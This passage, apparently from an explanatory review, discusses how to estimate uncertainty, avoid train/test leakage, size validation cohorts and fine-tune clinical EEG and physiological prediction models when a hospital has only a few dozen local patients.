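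Kavuncu and colleagues give no confidence interval for their Taiwanese results, but the Seoul results allow a rough estimate. The middle half of the 547 Seoul test operations had average errors between 2.70 and 4.68 BIS points. In a bell curve, the middle half of the values spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between operations is about

(4.68 − 2.70) / 1.35 ≈ 1.47

If patients in Taiwan vary as much, the average over 24 of them has a standard error of

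1.47 / √24 ≈ 0.30

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.6 points, either way, so the Taiwanese error of 4.69 could be anywhere from 4.1 to 5.3. The Seoul error is much more precise, at about ±0.1, because it comes from 547 operations.

The observed gap of 1.4 points has an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.0. Chance in which patients were sampled is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its size is uncertain. The increase in error, reported as 43%, could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

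The most doubtful assumption behind this estimate is that errors vary as little between patients in Taiwan as in Seoul. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Sample entropy analysis for the estimating depth of anaesthesia*, tested a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, on 24 patients from the same dataset. Kriplani and colleagues cite a spread of ±2.12 points around the random forest's average error. If 2.12 is the standard deviation between patients, and the network's errors vary as much, the interval widens to ±0.9 and the gap could be from 0.5 to 2.3.

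The calculation also counts every patient equally, whereas Kavuncu and colleagues average over windows. In Seoul, that average was 3.27, but the median error per operation was 3.58. The interval is also valid only if the 24 patients resemble a random sample of the patients on whom the hospital would use the model. The 24 were all healthy or only mildly ill, so the interval does not apply to frail patients or emergencies.

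The design effect gives a second estimate. The spread of the absolute errors across the Taiwanese windows follows from the two published error measures:

√(6.63² − 4.69²) ≈ 4.7

Treating all 1,901 windows as independent would give an interval of ±0.2, which is far too narrow. With 78 independent windows, the interval is ±1.0. This is wider than the ±0.6 from the Seoul operations, probably because 0.3 is too high a value for r; the Seoul figures suggest about 0.1. Even at ±1.0, the gap would be distinguishable from zero.

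### Resampling whole patients

A hospital with its own test data doesn't need to guess r. It can use the patient-level bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new cohorts from the existing one. For 24 patients, it works as follows:

1. Keep all windows of each patient together.
2. Draw 24 patients at random, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
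3. Calculate the average error over all windows of the drawn patients, counting a patient twice if drawn twice.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A typical draw contains only 15 or 16 different patients. If a few patients account for most of the error, the results will vary a lot from draw to draw and the interval will be wide. The method also works for AUROCs, which have no simple formula for clustered data. With only 24 patients, the interval is usually slightly too narrow, and resampling can't account for kinds of patients missing from the cohort.

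Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, used this method on networks that detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 121 children and Parkinson's disease in 149 adults. The best ADHD network had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 73%, with an interval of 66 to 80%. Guessing would give 50%. The data contained 15,014 EEG windows, and treating each one as an independent test would have narrowed the interval to less than one percentage point either way.

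To compare two models, researchers draw the same sample of patients for both and calculate the difference in performance on each draw. This removes much of the noise, since a patient who is difficult for one model is often difficult for the other. But 24 patients may not be enough to choose between similar networks. Kriplani and colleagues tested three versions of their network that differed only in filter width. On patients outside the training data, the average errors per patient were 6.3, 6.7 and 7.1 points, but the differences were not significant in a paired test with the patient as the unit.

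### When the same patient is in training and test data

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a test made too easy by leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into the training. In EEG studies, leakage usually comes from splitting short segments at random instead of by patient. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* explains why this inflates the results. Segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, so a network can learn to recognise the person and recall the label instead of detecting signs of the disease.

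Aggul measured the effect by testing the same type of model with both kinds of split. With a random split of windows, a random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6% for ADHD and 92.0% for Parkinson's disease. When each participant's windows were kept together, the random forest reached 61.0% and 56.2%, not far above guessing. The leaked results also looked much more certain. For ADHD, they varied by only 0.4 points between repeated random splits, compared with 15 points between groups of unseen children.

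Leakage has a smaller effect on BIS because BIS changes during the operation, so recognising the patient is not enough to predict the score. But neighbouring segments have almost the same EEG and BIS. Kriplani and colleagues put about 70% of their 5-second segments into the training set, so there was roughly a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that the segment just before or after a given test segment was in the training data.

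Kriplani and colleagues' lowest average errors on the 24 Taiwanese patients, 4.50 points with a random split and 6.03 with a patient-level split, come from different versions of their network. Switching from the random to the patient-level split raised the error from 4.87 to 6.03 for the version with the narrowest filters, and from 4.50 to 6.44 for the one with medium filters. These increases of 1.2 to 1.9 points are about as large as the change in error when Kavuncu and colleagues' network moved from Seoul to Taiwan. An earlier model that Kriplani and colleagues cite shows a similar rise on these patients, from 5.3 to 7.1.

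The same mistake makes fine-tuning look better than it is. Suppose a hospital continues training a Seoul model on a random selection of windows from its 24 patients and tests it on the remaining windows. The error might fall from 4.7 to 3.5 points. Only part of this improvement would carry over to future patients, because the model would have learned the traits of these 24 patients as well as patterns specific to the local monitors and staff. The unmodified model has never received data from any of these patients, so the comparison favours fine-tuning.

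A fair test uses only patients whose data played no part in fine-tuning or in smaller decisions, such as when to stop training or where to set the alarm threshold. Aggul, for example, made such decisions using only participants from the training group. If a hospital fine-tunes on 12 of its 24 patients and tests on the other 12, the interval widens from about ±0.6 to ±0.9 BIS points.

Cross-validation by patient avoids some of this loss. The hospital divides its 24 patients into five groups, fine-tunes the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each patient has been in the test group once. However, the five fine-tuned models share most of their training patients, so their results are not fully independent.

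Training and testing on the same person is legitimate only when the model is meant to be calibrated to each patient, which Kriplani and colleagues suggest doing from a short recording. The test should use the beginning of each operation for calibration and the later part for testing, as would happen in practice. Selecting segments at random would still be wrong, because the model could learn from data recorded after the segments it is tested on.

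### Rare events, subgroups and calibration

An average over 24 patients can be fairly accurate even when the test misses serious failures. If a network fails badly on 5% of patients, there is a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) that a cohort of 24 contains no such patients. Even if the network works well on all 24, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

Rare states within an operation have the same problem. In Kriplani and colleagues' random split, the average error was 3.2 points at a BIS of 20 to 40, but 7.9 points at 80 to 100, a range that included only 6.5% of the segments. If the error in that range doubled, the overall average would rise by only about half a point, although a large error in a patient who is waking up could matter a great deal. The effective sample is even smaller for forecasts of lighter anaesthesia, because each patient contributes at most one event.

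Estimates for subgroups are even less certain because each subgroup has fewer patients. If patients vary as much as those in Seoul, a difference between 14 women and 10 men would have to reach about 1.3 BIS points to be distinguishable from chance. If only 3 patients are over 60, the interval for their average error is nearly ±4 points. A small study that reports no difference between subgroups is therefore usually weak evidence that none exists.

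Checking calibration takes even more data, because it requires enough patients at each level of predicted risk. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, using a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, in which the predictions were perfectly calibrated by design. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk still ranged from 0 to about 30% across studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60 to 100%. A hospital that tested a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients could easily conclude that the model needed correction.

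### How many patients are enough?

The best-known rule comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset, tested six published models on them, and recommended at least 100 events (patients who have the outcome) and ideally 200 or more.

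The rule needs care when one patient can have several events. The Stockholm patients in Chaari and colleagues' study averaged 7.7 episodes of hypotension, so 13 of them would supply 100 episodes. That would meet the rule as worded but not serve its purpose, because episodes from the same patient are not independent.

Even 100 events from different patients are enough only for some measures. In simulations of a model for diagnosing blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that 100 events gave a fairly narrow interval for AUROC, with a total width of 0.09. The interval for the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.46 wide, so a slope estimated at 1 could really be about 0.8 or 1.2. With 200 events, the interval was still 0.33 wide.

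Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size for each model instead. The researcher specifies how well the model is likely to perform, how common the outcome is, how the predicted risks are distributed and how narrow the confidence interval for each performance measure should be. Each measure then has its own required sample size, and the largest is the minimum for the study. For the covid-19 model, estimating the AUROC required 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate.

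For a continuous outcome, one of the measures is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* gives the formula, in which SE is the desired standard error:

n = 4R²(1 − R²)² / SE²

Riley and colleagues apply this method to a model that estimates pain from brain scans and other measurements. The model's first test, on 53 people, gave an R² of 0.40 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Narrowing that interval to a total width of 0.1 would take 886 patients.

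Kavuncu and colleagues' network had an R² of 0.84 in Seoul, and at that value the formula gives a required sample of only about 132 patients. But estimating the variance of the errors, another recommended measure, required 235 patients in the pain example, about ten times the size of the Taiwanese cohort. This number was the same whether Riley and colleagues assumed an R² of 0.30 or 0.40. These formulas are for one prediction per patient, so they are only a rough guide for continuous monitoring.

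A hospital that only wants to know the average BIS error can calculate how many patients it needs from the spread between patients. With a standard deviation of 1.47 points, an interval of ±0.3 points requires about 92 patients, and ±0.2 requires about 208. The hospital should recruit more than that because some recordings will fail the quality checks. Riley and colleagues also recommend doing this kind of calculation before obtaining an existing dataset of fixed size, to check whether it can answer the question.

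Reporting standards make such weaknesses easier to notice. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that studies of prediction models should report, five of which are especially relevant to a small local test. It also defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data.

| Item | What authors should report | The Taiwanese test |
| --- | --- | --- |
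| 10 | Why the sample is large enough | No calculation, but few public datasets have both EEG and BIS |
| 20c | How the patients compare with those in the training data | No comparison |
| 21 | Number of patients and events in each analysis | 24 patients, number of events missing |
| 23a | Results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Neither intervals nor subgroups |
| 26 | How limitations such as sample size affect the results | Discussed, with a call for larger studies |

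The checklist covers reporting, not quality, so a study can satisfy every item and still be too small. A companion checklist, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, adds that authors who do not account for clustering should say so.

### Testing on several hospitals

Patients at one hospital share its equipment and staff, so the problem of clustering returns at a higher level. Suppose that a model's true average error differs between hospitals with a standard deviation of 1 BIS point, and between patients within a hospital with one of 1.47. If researchers test 120 patients at a single hospital, their estimate of the average error across hospitals has a standard error of

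√(1² + 1.47² / 120) ≈ 1.0

With 24 patients at each of five hospitals, it is

√(1² / 5 + 1.47² / 120) ≈ 0.47

The number of patients is the same, but the second estimate is more than twice as precise.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested whether data from several hospitals can predict a model's performance at a new one. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources, some of which combine several hospitals. They set one source aside to stand in for the new hospital and used the other four to estimate how well a model would perform there.

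Leinonen and colleagues made this estimate in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the recordings from all four sources and divides them at random. Leave-source-out cross-validation trains on three sources and tests on the fourth, repeating this until each source has been the test set. They compared both estimates with the model's actual AUROC at the fifth source, and repeated the experiment until each of the five sources had been the new hospital once. In the table, a positive bias means the estimate was too optimistic, and the typical error is the RMSE of the estimates.

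| Model | Bias, ordinary | Bias, leave-source-out | Typical error, ordinary | Typical error, leave-source-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for all four models. Leave-source-out estimates were close to correct on average but could still be far off for any one hospital. Using them only reduced the residual network's typical error from 0.159 to 0.137, because they varied more. Five sources is a small number for measuring a bias, and one or two of them could account for the residual network's large measured bias. But the direction of the bias is well supported. When Leinonen and colleagues trained on a single source, cross-validation within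 it overestimated the average AUROC at the other sources in 19 of 20 combinations of model and source.

A further experiment suggests why random splits give misleading results. A network trained to predict a recording's source from the ECG, age and sex was right 97% of the time, whereas always choosing the largest source would have been right 42% of the time. Models can evidently detect differences between hospitals, and with a random split they can use those differences in the test as well.

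Leave-source-out testing is too pessimistic when there are only two or three sources, because removing one takes away much of the variety in the training data. This limits its use in anaesthesia. Of the open datasets described earlier, only VitalDB from Seoul and the NTUH set from Taiwan are regularly used to estimate BIS from raw EEG. Leaving out the NTUH set means training on VitalDB alone, as Kavuncu and colleagues did, and leaving out VitalDB means training on the 24 patients in the NTUH set.

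## How does fine-tuning on a small local cohort work?

A hospital that has labelled data from a few dozen patients to test a model can also use some of that data to fine-tune it. The change can be as small as adding one number to every prediction, or as large as new values for all 6.8 million weights of the EEG network by Kavuncu and colleagues. With so few patients, the main decision is how much of the network to leave unchanged.

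### The procedure

1. Convert the local recordings to the channels, units, sampling rate and filtering of the source data.
2. Run the source model unchanged on all local patients and save its predictions. This is the direct transfer result that fine-tuning has to beat.
3. Divide the patients into an adaptation group for training, a validation group for choosing settings and a test group. Look only at the errors of the adaptation and validation patients for now.
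4. Decide which parameters may change.
5. Train at a low learning rate, meaning that each update changes the weights only slightly.
6. Check the error on the validation patients regularly, stop when it no longer falls, and keep the weights that gave the lowest error.
7. Test once on the untouched patients, and compare the result with the saved predictions for the same patients.

Fine-tuning without first converting local data to the format the network takes wastes local labels on a problem that software could have fixed. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) applied a network trained on hospital ultrasound images to images from a handheld probe that costs $1,350. The handheld images are tall, but the network takes wide ones. When the team resized them to fit, which squeezed the head by a factor of 2.3 along one axis,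 the average error was 49 mm. Keeping the proportions reduced the error to 16 mm without any training, though that was still seven times the error on hospital images.

A channel that the local equipment lacks is harder to deal with. Filling it with zeros is a poor solution if zero had a meaning in the source data, as it did for the propofol pump in Jia's model. An alternative is to change the source data. *Transfer Learning for Automatic Sleep Staging Using a Pre-Gelled Electrode Grid* reports that fine-tuning on only 12 recordings worked better when the source recordings were first altered to resemble the local channels.

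The checklist *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* also recommends measuring a model's performance on the new data before updating it. The model may not need an update, and if it does, the pattern of its errors helps to choose one. If the network's predictions are too high for nearly every adaptation patient, a simple offset is worth trying first.

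Van Der Aar, Van Den Ende and colleagues (2024) give typical values for the learning rate and stopping point in *Deep transfer learning for automated single-lead EEG sleep staging*. They trained a network on 94 healthy sleepers and fine-tuned it on 6 to 24 patients with sleep disorders, at a tenth of the original learning rate. The network performed best after 5 to 35 training iterations and then began to overfit, sooner when there were fewer patients. Training from scratch took at least 80 iterations. Suitable learning rates differ widely between networks. *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* used a rate a hundred times lower still, so the rate has to be chosen by testing on the validation patients.

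Huerta, Banerjee and colleagues did not take these precautions in *ECG Quality Assessment from a PCG-Oriented Device Using a Minimal Fine-Tuning Strategy*. They retrained every layer of a network that separates clean from noisy heart recordings, using a fixed and fairly high learning rate for 30 passes through the data, and describe no validation group. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 87.6% with 10 local patients but fell to 49.2% with 25, below the roughly 62% that labelling every recording "clean" would have scored. The team suspects overfitting, but unstable training at the high learning rate seems at least as likely, because more patients should reduce overfitting and the drop was consistent over ten random selections of patients.

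### When there are too few patients to split three ways

With 24 patients, a split might give 12 for adaptation, 4 for validation and 8 for testing. If errors vary between patients as much as in Seoul, the average error over the 8 test patients is uncertain by about ±1.2 BIS points. Four validation patients are also too few to choose reliably between similar settings.

Nested cross-validation gives every patient a turn in each role, with one loop for testing and another inside it for choosing settings:

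1. Divide the 24 patients into six groups of four and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 20 into five groups of four. For each candidate setting, such as "last layer only" or "all layers", fine-tune on four of these groups and measure the error on the fifth. Repeat until each group has been the fifth.
3. Take the setting with the lowest average error and fine-tune on all 20 patients, for as many iterations as worked best in the previous step. Test on the four patients set aside.
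4. Repeat everything with each of the other groups set aside, and average the six results.

With five candidate settings, this takes 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 trial runs and 6 final runs, which is feasible for a small network. *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction* points out that each round may select a different setting. The average therefore estimates how well the whole procedure works, not how well any one model does. To get a model for use, the hospital chooses a setting by cross-validation on all 24 patients and then fine-tunes on all of them.

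*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) tested validation methods on pure noise, where a model should be right only half the time. Ordinary cross-validation, which used the same data to choose settings and to report accuracy, gave results well above 50% in small samples, and some bias remained even with a sample of 1,000. Nested cross-validation gave unbiased results at every sample size. In 55 published studies that used machine learning to identify autism, smaller samples also went with higher reported accuracy, and sample size alone explained 49% of the variation in accuracy.

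### What to change, from one number to all of them

The table lists the options in rough order of size, using the network by Kavuncu and colleagues as a guide. The number for the last layer is based on the assumption that a single layer computes BIS from the network's 384 features.

| What changes | Numbers to learn | What it can repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offset of the output | 1 | A constant error, or label shift in a risk model |
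| Offset and slope | 2 | Also predictions that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Normalisation statistics | None from labels, but a mean and spread per feature | Input differences that affect all patients alike, such as gain or image colour |
| Last layer | 385 | Concept shift, if the existing features still contain the needed information |
| Low-rank updates | About 3,000 for a layer of 384 × 384 weights | Moderate changes in the features, or mixtures of shifts |
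| All layers | 6.8 million | Any kind of shift, given enough patients |

For a risk model, the offset belongs on the log-odds scale, where it repairs pure label shift exactly. In the earlier example, a dip in the pressure curve meant a 31% risk of hypotension at a hospital where hypotension followed 10% of the time. At a hospital where it follows 4% of the time, all odds have to shrink by the same factor:

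(0.04 / 0.96) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.375

A risk of 31% corresponds to odds of 0.444. Multiplying these odds by 0.375 gives 0.167, or a risk of 14%, which is correct for the second hospital. The same factor corrects the risk for patients without the dip.

A slope helps when the error depends on the predicted value. If a network predicts 35 when BIS is 30 and 65 when it is 70, its average error may be zero, so an offset would not help. Multiplying each prediction's distance from 50 by 4/3 corrects both values. Neither an offset nor a positive slope changes the AUROC, so a hospital whose model ranks patients badly needs a larger change.

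Statisticians can use a formal test to choose the smallest sufficient update. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) compare a fully refitted model with the original, then with a version that has new offsets, and then with one that also has new slopes. They choose the first version that the refitted model does not significantly improve on. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that this rule led to fewer updates than updating at every opportunity. However, the test assumes independent patients, so if a hospital applied it to thousands of EEG windows from 20 people, it would nearly always select a full refit.

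Recomputing normalisation statistics works inside the network. Many networks standardise each feature x after a layer, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the source data, and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) replaces batch normalisation's μ and σ with values from local recordings and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If an amplifier raises every cell of the frequency map by 1.6 dB, each feature after the first layer shifts by a constant amount. Its local mean shifts by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes the difference. The method needs no labels, but *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) warns that it needs enough local data. Like standardising each patient separately, the method can also remove real differences in depth of anaesthesia.

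Researchers often retrain only the last layer, assuming that the earlier ones have learned general features. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layer to retrain depends on how the new data differ from the original training data. They retrained one part of a network at a time and froze the rest. Retraining the first layers worked best for corrupted images, while retraining the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed. On tissue images from a new hospital, where lighting differed, accuracy was 86.2% without fine-tuning, 90.1% after retraining the last layer, 92.3% after retraining all layers and 95.6% after retraining only the first.

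By this logic, a hospital with a different EEG amplifier should try fine-tuning the first layers, and one that records GE Entropy instead of BIS should try the last. But Lee, Chen and colleagues had plenty of images for comparing the options, and their automatic rules for choosing a layer did no better than choosing by hand. A hospital with only four validation patients could easily choose the wrong layers.

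Low-rank updates keep the original weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices:

W + B × A

If W has 384 rows and 384 columns, B might be 384 × 4 and A 4 × 384. Together, B and A have 3,072 numbers, about 2% of the 147,456 in W. Every layer can then change, but only in a few directions at once.

*Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models for Event-Based Burst-Suppression Detection in ICU* (Vasta, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest EEG experiment, in which three pretrained networks were adapted to find bursts in the EEG of 25 deeply sedated patients in Zurich. The networks were always tested on a patient left out of the training. Updating all layers worked best for every network, even though adjusting fewer parameters should reduce overfitting. For the most accurate network, the F1 score was 0.87 with all layers updated, 0.79 with only new output layers trained and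 0.75 with low-rank updates.

This comparison probably favours full fine-tuning. The team chose a low learning rate to keep full fine-tuning stable and used the same rate when adjusting fewer weights, which often requires larger steps. The networks also had to learn a new task, because they had never been trained to detect bursts. A Seoul network that already estimates BIS has less to learn. However, Van Der Aar and colleagues kept the task the same, and freezing layers did not help them either. Reducing the number of adjustable weights is evidently only one way to limit overfitting, and using a low learning rate with early stopping is another.

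### When an offset is worth learning

The simplest update shows how patient numbers limit all the others. Suppose a network's average error across all local patients, its bias, is b, and that the patients' own mean errors vary around b with a standard deviation of s. The hospital calculates the average error of n patients and subtracts it from all future predictions. This estimate misses the true bias by a random amount with variance s²/n, so the expected squared bias changes from b² to

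s² / n

The correction therefore pays when n is greater than s²/b². With a bias of 2 BIS points and a standard deviation of 4, that is

4² / 2² = 4

so the hospital needs more than 4 patients. With 10 patients, the bias that typically remains is √(16 / 10) ≈ 1.3 points. The formula counts patients, not windows.

The benefit for an individual patient is smaller than one would expect from these numbers. A patient's mean error is typically √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points before the correction and √(4² + 1.6) ≈ 4.2 after it. Even a perfect offset would leave an error of 4.0, because an offset cannot reduce the differences between patients, which account for most of the error in this example.

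Gao and colleagues compared the same ultrasound model with two different reference measurements, so their study can be used to test the formula. In ten patients, the model's measurement was on average 8.1 mm smaller than the sonographer's on the same image, with a standard deviation of 3.9 mm. This makes s²/b² about 0.2, so even one patient should be enough. Correcting each patient's measurement with an offset learned from the other nine reduced the average error from 8.1 to 3.5 mm.

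The bias was only 3.5 mm against same-day measurements from hospital equipment, but the standard deviation was 20.9 mm. With these values, the formula requires about 37 patients. Gao and colleagues had 17 for each estimate, and the offset raised the average error from 15.7 to 17.4 mm. Two outliers contributed to the increase, and the formula applies to squared rather than absolute errors, but it correctly predicted both times whether the error would rise or fall.

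### Penalising distance from the source weights

Fine-tuning larger parts of a network needs some way to limit how far the weights move. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

J(w) = L(w) + (α / 2) × Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Here L(w) is the average error on the local adaptation data, wᵢ is a weight and wᵢ⁰ is its value after training on the source dataset. If α is 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If α is very large, the weights hardly move and the result is direct transfer. The validation patients are used to choose a value in between. Standard weight decay instead pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from what the model learned from the source data. Early stopping has a similar effect to the penalty because it gives the weights less time to move.

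The offset example shows why the penalty helps. If the offset is the only adjustable number, it starts at 0, and L is the mean squared error, then α = 2 makes training settle on half of the observed average error. With four patients, the full offset leaves an expected squared bias of 16 / 4 = 4, no better than doing nothing. Half the offset leaves

(½)² × 4 + (½)² × 4 = 2

or about 1.4 BIS points instead of 2. The first term is the bias that the half-sized offset fails to remove, and the second is the chance error it adds. The best α depends on the true bias, which the hospital does not know, so it can still choose badly.

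The penalty treats all weights alike, although a small change in one may affect the predictions more than a large change in another. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also tested a version that multiplies each squared distance by the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the source predictions depend on it. This version requires the source data, which are available for VitalDB. They still recommend the plain penalty as the standard starting point. Van Calster and colleagues first adjust the offsets and slopes, then apply the penalty to further changes from that corrected model. This improved calibration in their data.

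### How fine-tuning fails

A network fine-tuned on very few patients fits their peculiarities. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on just two images for 600 updates. On other patients, the average distance between its predictions and hand-drawn outlines then rose from 9.5 to 11.8 mm, and errors of more than 40 mm became almost twice as common. Through repeated training on the same two heads, the model had lost some of the general shape it had learned from 800 hospital images.

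Larger local datasets reduce overfitting but not forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from the source data. When Fiorillo and colleagues fine-tuned their sleep network on thousands of recordings from Bern, its F1 score rose from 72.5 to 77.3 on Bern recordings but fell from 76.5 to 70.2 on the public source datasets. Both new scores are within 0.3 points of those of the network trained only on Bern data, so after fine-tuning, the earlier training on source data gave almost no advantage.

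Forgetting can be far worse when the new task differs more from the original one. In *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026), updating all layers for a new type of image cut accuracy on kidney CT from 99% to 27%. Training small added modules instead left it unchanged at 99%, because the original weights stayed frozen, but accuracy on the new images was about 4 percentage points lower. Low-rank updates don't always prevent forgetting. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) trained a model with standard low-rank updates on one medical dataset and then on another, and performance on the first fell by more than 50%, probably because the second round of training overwrote the updates from the first.

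Forgetting harms a hospital when a local patient resembles someone in the VitalDB source data but nobody in the adaptation group. Mixing some VitalDB recordings into the adaptation data would help preserve what the model learned from them. Lower accuracy in Seoul may not matter to the hospital, and it can keep a copy of the original model.

A faulty device is more dangerous because the local test can't reveal it. If the hospital's pressure sensors hang 10 cm too low, every label will be 7 to 8 mmHg too high. A model fine-tuned on those labels to estimate MAP from other signals will learn to add the same amount. Its error on the test patients will fall because their labels have the same fault, but it will estimate 70 mmHg for a patient whose true pressure is 62. If somebody later hangs the sensors correctly, the model's estimates will be too high compared with the new readings, and staff will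 be able to measure the error.

Local treatment habits cause a similar problem in forecasts. Suppose a certain fall in blood pressure would lead to hypotension in 60% of patients without treatment, but staff act early and prevent two-thirds of these episodes. The recordings then show hypotension after only 20% of such falls. A model fine-tuned on them will predict 20%, which is correct as long as staff keep acting early. If they start to wait for the alarm, the true risk will rise towards 60% while the model still predicts 20%. Good local calibration doesn't prevent this error, because the model was calibrated to outcomes under the present treatment.

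Fine-tuning can also give poor results for groups missing from the adaptation sample. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain this with simple linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. For example, a network might have one feature that is active only in younger patients, another active only in older ones, and a last layer that multiplies both by a shared weight. All weights start at 1. At the new hospital every output should be 50% higher, but the adaptation sample contains only younger patients.

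Fine-tuning only the last layer raises its shared weight to 1.5, which is correct for both groups. Fine-tuning all the weights raises the shared weight and the younger patients' weight to √1.5 ≈ 1.22 each. Their product is 1.5, so the output for younger patients is correct. No training example activates the older patients' weight, so it stays at 1 and their output rises by only 22% instead of 50%.

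Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on ten image datasets. On images like those used for fine-tuning, updating all layers averaged 85% accuracy, and updating only the last layer averaged 83%. On images from other sources, updating all layers averaged 59%, and updating only the last layer averaged 66%. Training the last layer first and then all layers did better on both kinds of image. A Seoul BIS network already has a trained last layer, so the problem should be milder if the hospital keeps that layer instead of replacing it.

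Retraining only the last layer is not always safer for a group missing from the adaptation sample. If the older patients in the example had needed no correction, their output would have been 50% too high after the last-layer update, 22% too high after full fine-tuning, and correct without fine-tuning. Which case applies cannot be determined from an adaptation sample with no older patients. If 3 of 24 local patients are over 60, as estimated for the Taiwanese cohort, a random choice of 12 for adaptation has an 11% chance of including none of them. Splitting the patients so that the adaptation and test groups both include someone over 60 avoids this, but one or two people are still a weak basis for adjusting a model to everyone over 60.

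## How many local patients does fine-tuning need?

Fine-tuning on a single local patient raised accuracy by 14 percentage points in one published experiment, while fine-tuning on 93 patients left a model no better than guessing in another. Learning curves, which plot performance against the number of local patients, help explain such differences. Direct transfer gives a flat line because it uses no local labels. Fine-tuning starts at the same level and normally improves with more patients. Training from scratch starts near guessing and may need thousands of patients to catch up.

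For models of anaesthetic depth or hypotension trained on VitalDB, no published study appears to have measured how performance changes with the number of local patients used for fine-tuning. He and colleagues fine-tuned with only one sample size, 20 Chinese patients. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surgical video, intensive care and heart recordings.

### Starting from operating-room recordings

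The closest experiment is *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on either VitalDB or MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive-care recordings from a Boston hospital. It then adapted them to five prediction tasks outside the operating room, using MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital. Pretraining on VitalDB gave no consistent benefit on average. The largest average gain came from pretraining on MIMIC-III and retraining only the last layer.

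VitalDB may still be a good source for another operating room. Moving from surgery to intensive care changes the patients, drugs and outcomes as well as the hospital, while MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV share a hospital and a type of ward. But the result shows that pretrained weights are not always better than random ones, even when the pretraining and target datasets contain the same kinds of waveform.

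*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* (2020) describes networks that learn from vital signs in one hospital's operating rooms and pass their output to a second model, which makes the predictions. Fine-tuning such a network at another hospital gave better predictions than using it unchanged or training a new one there, and it took far less time than training a new one. However, this comparison doesn't show how many local patients fine-tuning needs.

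The number probably depends on whether the model detects a patient's current state or forecasts a later one. Peng and colleagues trained networks on all of VitalDB's training patients and then on a selected fifth of them, several hundred people. The AUROC for detecting light anaesthesia from signals other than the EEG was 0.88 with both training sets. For seven forecasts, including hypotension and low blood oxygen, the average AUROC fell from 0.630 with the full set to 0.578 with the fifth, losing 40% of the advantage over guessing. A random fifth might have done worse, because the team chose patients whose combined effect on training resembled that of the full dataset. This selection method requires labels for every patient in the full dataset.

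### Stroke volume in heart surgery and liver transplants

Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to other patients and better labels within one hospital. Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. The usual reference method needs a catheter in the pulmonary artery, which is risky, so anaesthetists mostly reserve it for heart surgery, liver transplants and some critically ill patients. Commercial monitors instead estimate stroke volume from the pressure wave in an ordinary arterial line.

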